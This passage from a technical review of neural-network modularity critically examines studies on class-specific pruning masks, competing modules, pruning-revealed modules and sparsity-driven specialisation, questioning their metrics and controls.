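Some or all of the separate masks' advantage in balanced accuracy could come from accepting more images, rather than from telling classes apart better. With 1,000 test images per class, the typical class mask accepts 821 images correctly and more than 2,000 wrongly, while the shared mask accepts about 480 correctly and 520 wrongly. The shared mask assigns each image to one of ten classes. The class masks make ten separate yes-or-no decisions, and they were trained on equal numbers of yes and no examples, which makes a yes more likely. Plotting correct against false acceptances at every cut-off would show whether the class masks are better at telling classes apart.

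The ten separate networks are a fairer comparison because they also make yes-or-no classifications. With a quarter of the weights removed, the masks with shared weights scored seven points higher than the separate networks, and with three quarters removed, they scored about one point higher (0.772 against 0.760). If anything, these results favour sharing weights, since the version whose classes had no weights in common did worse.

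Another worry is that Stefański and colleagues choose the mask by class label, which would reveal the answer if each image ran only through the mask for its own class. The published scores seem to avoid this problem. A cat network that accepted every image would have a recall of 1 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5, so the test must include images of other classes. But the scores don't measure how well the system sorts an unlabelled image into one of ten classes. That would require running all ten masks and comparing their outputs, and the paper doesn't report an accuracy for this.

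The masks overlapped by about 0.86 in shallow layers and 0.31 in deep ones, which Stefański and colleagues interpret as shared early features followed by specialisation. They do not state what share of each layer's weights these masks kept. Random masks overlap by 0.14 if each keeps a quarter of the weights, by 0.31 if each keeps 47% and by 0.60 if each keeps three quarters, so the deep figure could be above, at or below chance. Random masks that kept 92% of the weights would match the shallow figure, so it might only mean that the method removed few weights there.

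The weight counts suggest much more sharing across the whole network than the overlap of 0.31 in the deep layers. With half the weights removed, each mask keeps about 63,000. The paper lists 72,000 weights for its method, against 629,000 for ten separate networks. If the 72,000 includes every weight that any class uses, any two masks share at least 54,000, an overlap of 0.75 or more. In that case, either the deep layers are an exception in a mostly shared network, or the 0.31 comes from much smaller masks.

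Differences in mask overlap between pairs of classes are better evidence of specialisation, because every mask has the same total size. In deep layers, the masks of related animals such as cats and dogs overlapped slightly more (0.33 to 0.36) than those of unrelated classes (0.27 to 0.31), as expected.

Results from heavier pruning also suggest that many classes may share a core set of weights. Once the masks had lost more than 70% to 80% of their weights, their overlap rose sharply and accuracy fell. Random masks would overlap less as they shrank. The weights that survive longest are apparently ones that many classes keep, although all the masks started from the same random weights and might keep some of them for that reason alone.

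### Modules that compete for images

In all of these methods, class labels determined which inputs used which parts of the network. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) uses the network's own activity instead. It divides a layer of 512 units into four modules and, for each image, runs only the module with the strongest response. Training rewards a clear winner for every image. It also rewards roughly equal use of the four modules across images, which prevents one module from taking over. The labels are used only in the usual classification error.

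On 100 classes from ImageNet, the modular network scored 57.84% and an ordinary one 58.77%. The mutual information between an image's class and the module that responded most strongly was 0.65 in the modular network and 0.04 in the ordinary one. A value of 1.39 would mean that the class fully determines the module. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

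For the removal test, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that responded most strongly to most of its images. They divided an ordinary network into four blocks in the same way. Then they removed one module or block at a time and measured how many percentage points accuracy fell on its own classes and on all the others.

| Network | Layer | Loss on the module's own classes | Loss on other classes | Difference |
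|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with competition | Second hidden layer | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary | Second hidden layer | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Trained with competition | Third hidden layer | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary | Third hidden layer | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In the second layer, the difference is almost as large in the ordinary network, although nothing in its training favoured these particular blocks. This is probably because any block matters more to some classes than to others, and assigning each class to its most active block picks out those pairings. A removal that harms the target class about 11 points more than the rest is therefore weak evidence of modules, unless an arbitrary division of the same layer gives a clearly smaller difference.

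The third layer passes that comparison. Removing a module there harmed its own classes three times as much as the others, compared with one and a half times as much in the ordinary network. But the other classes still lost nine points, so the specialisation is partial at best. The figures also come from one training run per network.

A link between modules and classes does not show that each module can work alone. Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a network with the same rewards but kept all four modules running. Its modules also became linked to particular classes, but accuracy fell when only the linked module ran, because each had learned to depend on the others. Similarly, an ordinary classifier could have channels that respond clearly more to cats and still be unable to recognise cats with those channels alone.

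### Tasks whose parts are known

For some artificial tasks, we know in advance which parts of the work should be separate, whereas we don't know this for recognising cats and recognising trucks. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) trained networks on logical functions of four inputs, in which two of the outputs depend only on the first two inputs and the other two only on the last two. A perfectly modular network would have no connections between the parts that compute each pair of outputs.

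Patil and colleagues measured the connection between an input and an output by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each path between them and adding up the results. In networks with one hidden layer, the paths within each half were significantly stronger than those between the halves. In networks with two or three hidden layers, they were not significantly stronger, although these networks also learned the task perfectly. Because the measure leaves out the signs of the weights, it can't show whether paths between the halves cancel out. If they do, the halves of the deeper networks could still function separately.

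Patil and colleagues found the division by pruning the network. They repeatedly removed units and then single connections, retraining each time, for as long as the network kept its accuracy. They also tried this on a network that reads two handwritten digits side by side and names both. In 33 of 36 trials, covering nine network shapes, pruning left two completely separate modules. Because they retrained the weights after every cut, pruning may have created this separation rather than revealed an existing one.

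The method found modules less often when the parts of a task shared more of their inputs. That may help explain why Zhang's pruned vision transformer became sparser without separating its classes, since cats and trucks appear in the same pixels, unlike two digits placed side by side.

A network can still develop modules when its tasks share inputs. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained one network to compute five results from the same two numbers, such as a + b, ab and a². A penalty on the size of the weights (L1, the same kind that *DRNet* applies to its gates) pushed unneeded weights to zero. They scored how far each weight's influence was concentrated on a single result. In the deepest of three blocks of weights, the median score was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. The first block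 changed much less. An L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without pushing them all the way to zero, produced less specialisation.

Pressure to be sparse can produce specialised parts, so sparse and modular are not always rival explanations. Shi and colleagues applied that pressure throughout training, while Zhang pruned a network that had already learned its task, which could be another reason their results differ.

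They also ran only the weights important for one result and found that accuracy on that result held up while accuracy on the others fell. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each result has its own output units and the test also switches off output weights that the chosen result does not need. Accuracy on the other results would therefore fall even if all five shared every hidden unit. Leaving the output layer intact, or giving all five results the same output units, would make the test more convincing.

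The reverse experiment is to build the separation into the wiring and test whether separate functions follow. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) connected two recurrent networks of 25 neurons each and showed each one a different handwritten digit. The correct answer is one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether they have the same parity (both odd or both even). Each network therefore only has to recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

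They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist. A standard measure of how modular the wiring is then equals

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which runs from 0 when every connection exists to 0.5 when none do. Specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, which means that fewer than about 11% of the connections existed. It rose sharply only when there were very few. Modular wiring can therefore coexist with mixed functions, which is also what Rossigneux and Haroun found in a network trained to cluster its weights: its mutual information between modules and classes was only 0.05.

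Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways, with similar results. In one, they trained a new classifier to read each digit from one module's activity. In another, they trained a classifier on both modules and then removed one module. Both methods show where information about a digit is available, but not necessarily which module the original network relies on.

Modules specialised more when they received separate inputs, when the digits varied independently, and when resources were scarce. When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise two digits by itself. Independent sub-tasks are not always enough to produce specialisation. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) describes a memory task with two independent channels of information. Units responded to a mixture of both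 channels unless training penalised the information shared between groups of units.

An ordinary VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 meets few of these conditions. All ten classes are read from the same input pixels, many share features, and the network has far more channels than the task requires. Separate modules for each class could still form, as they did for the two additions that Csordás and colleagues studied, but those additions had separate inputs as well as separate outputs.
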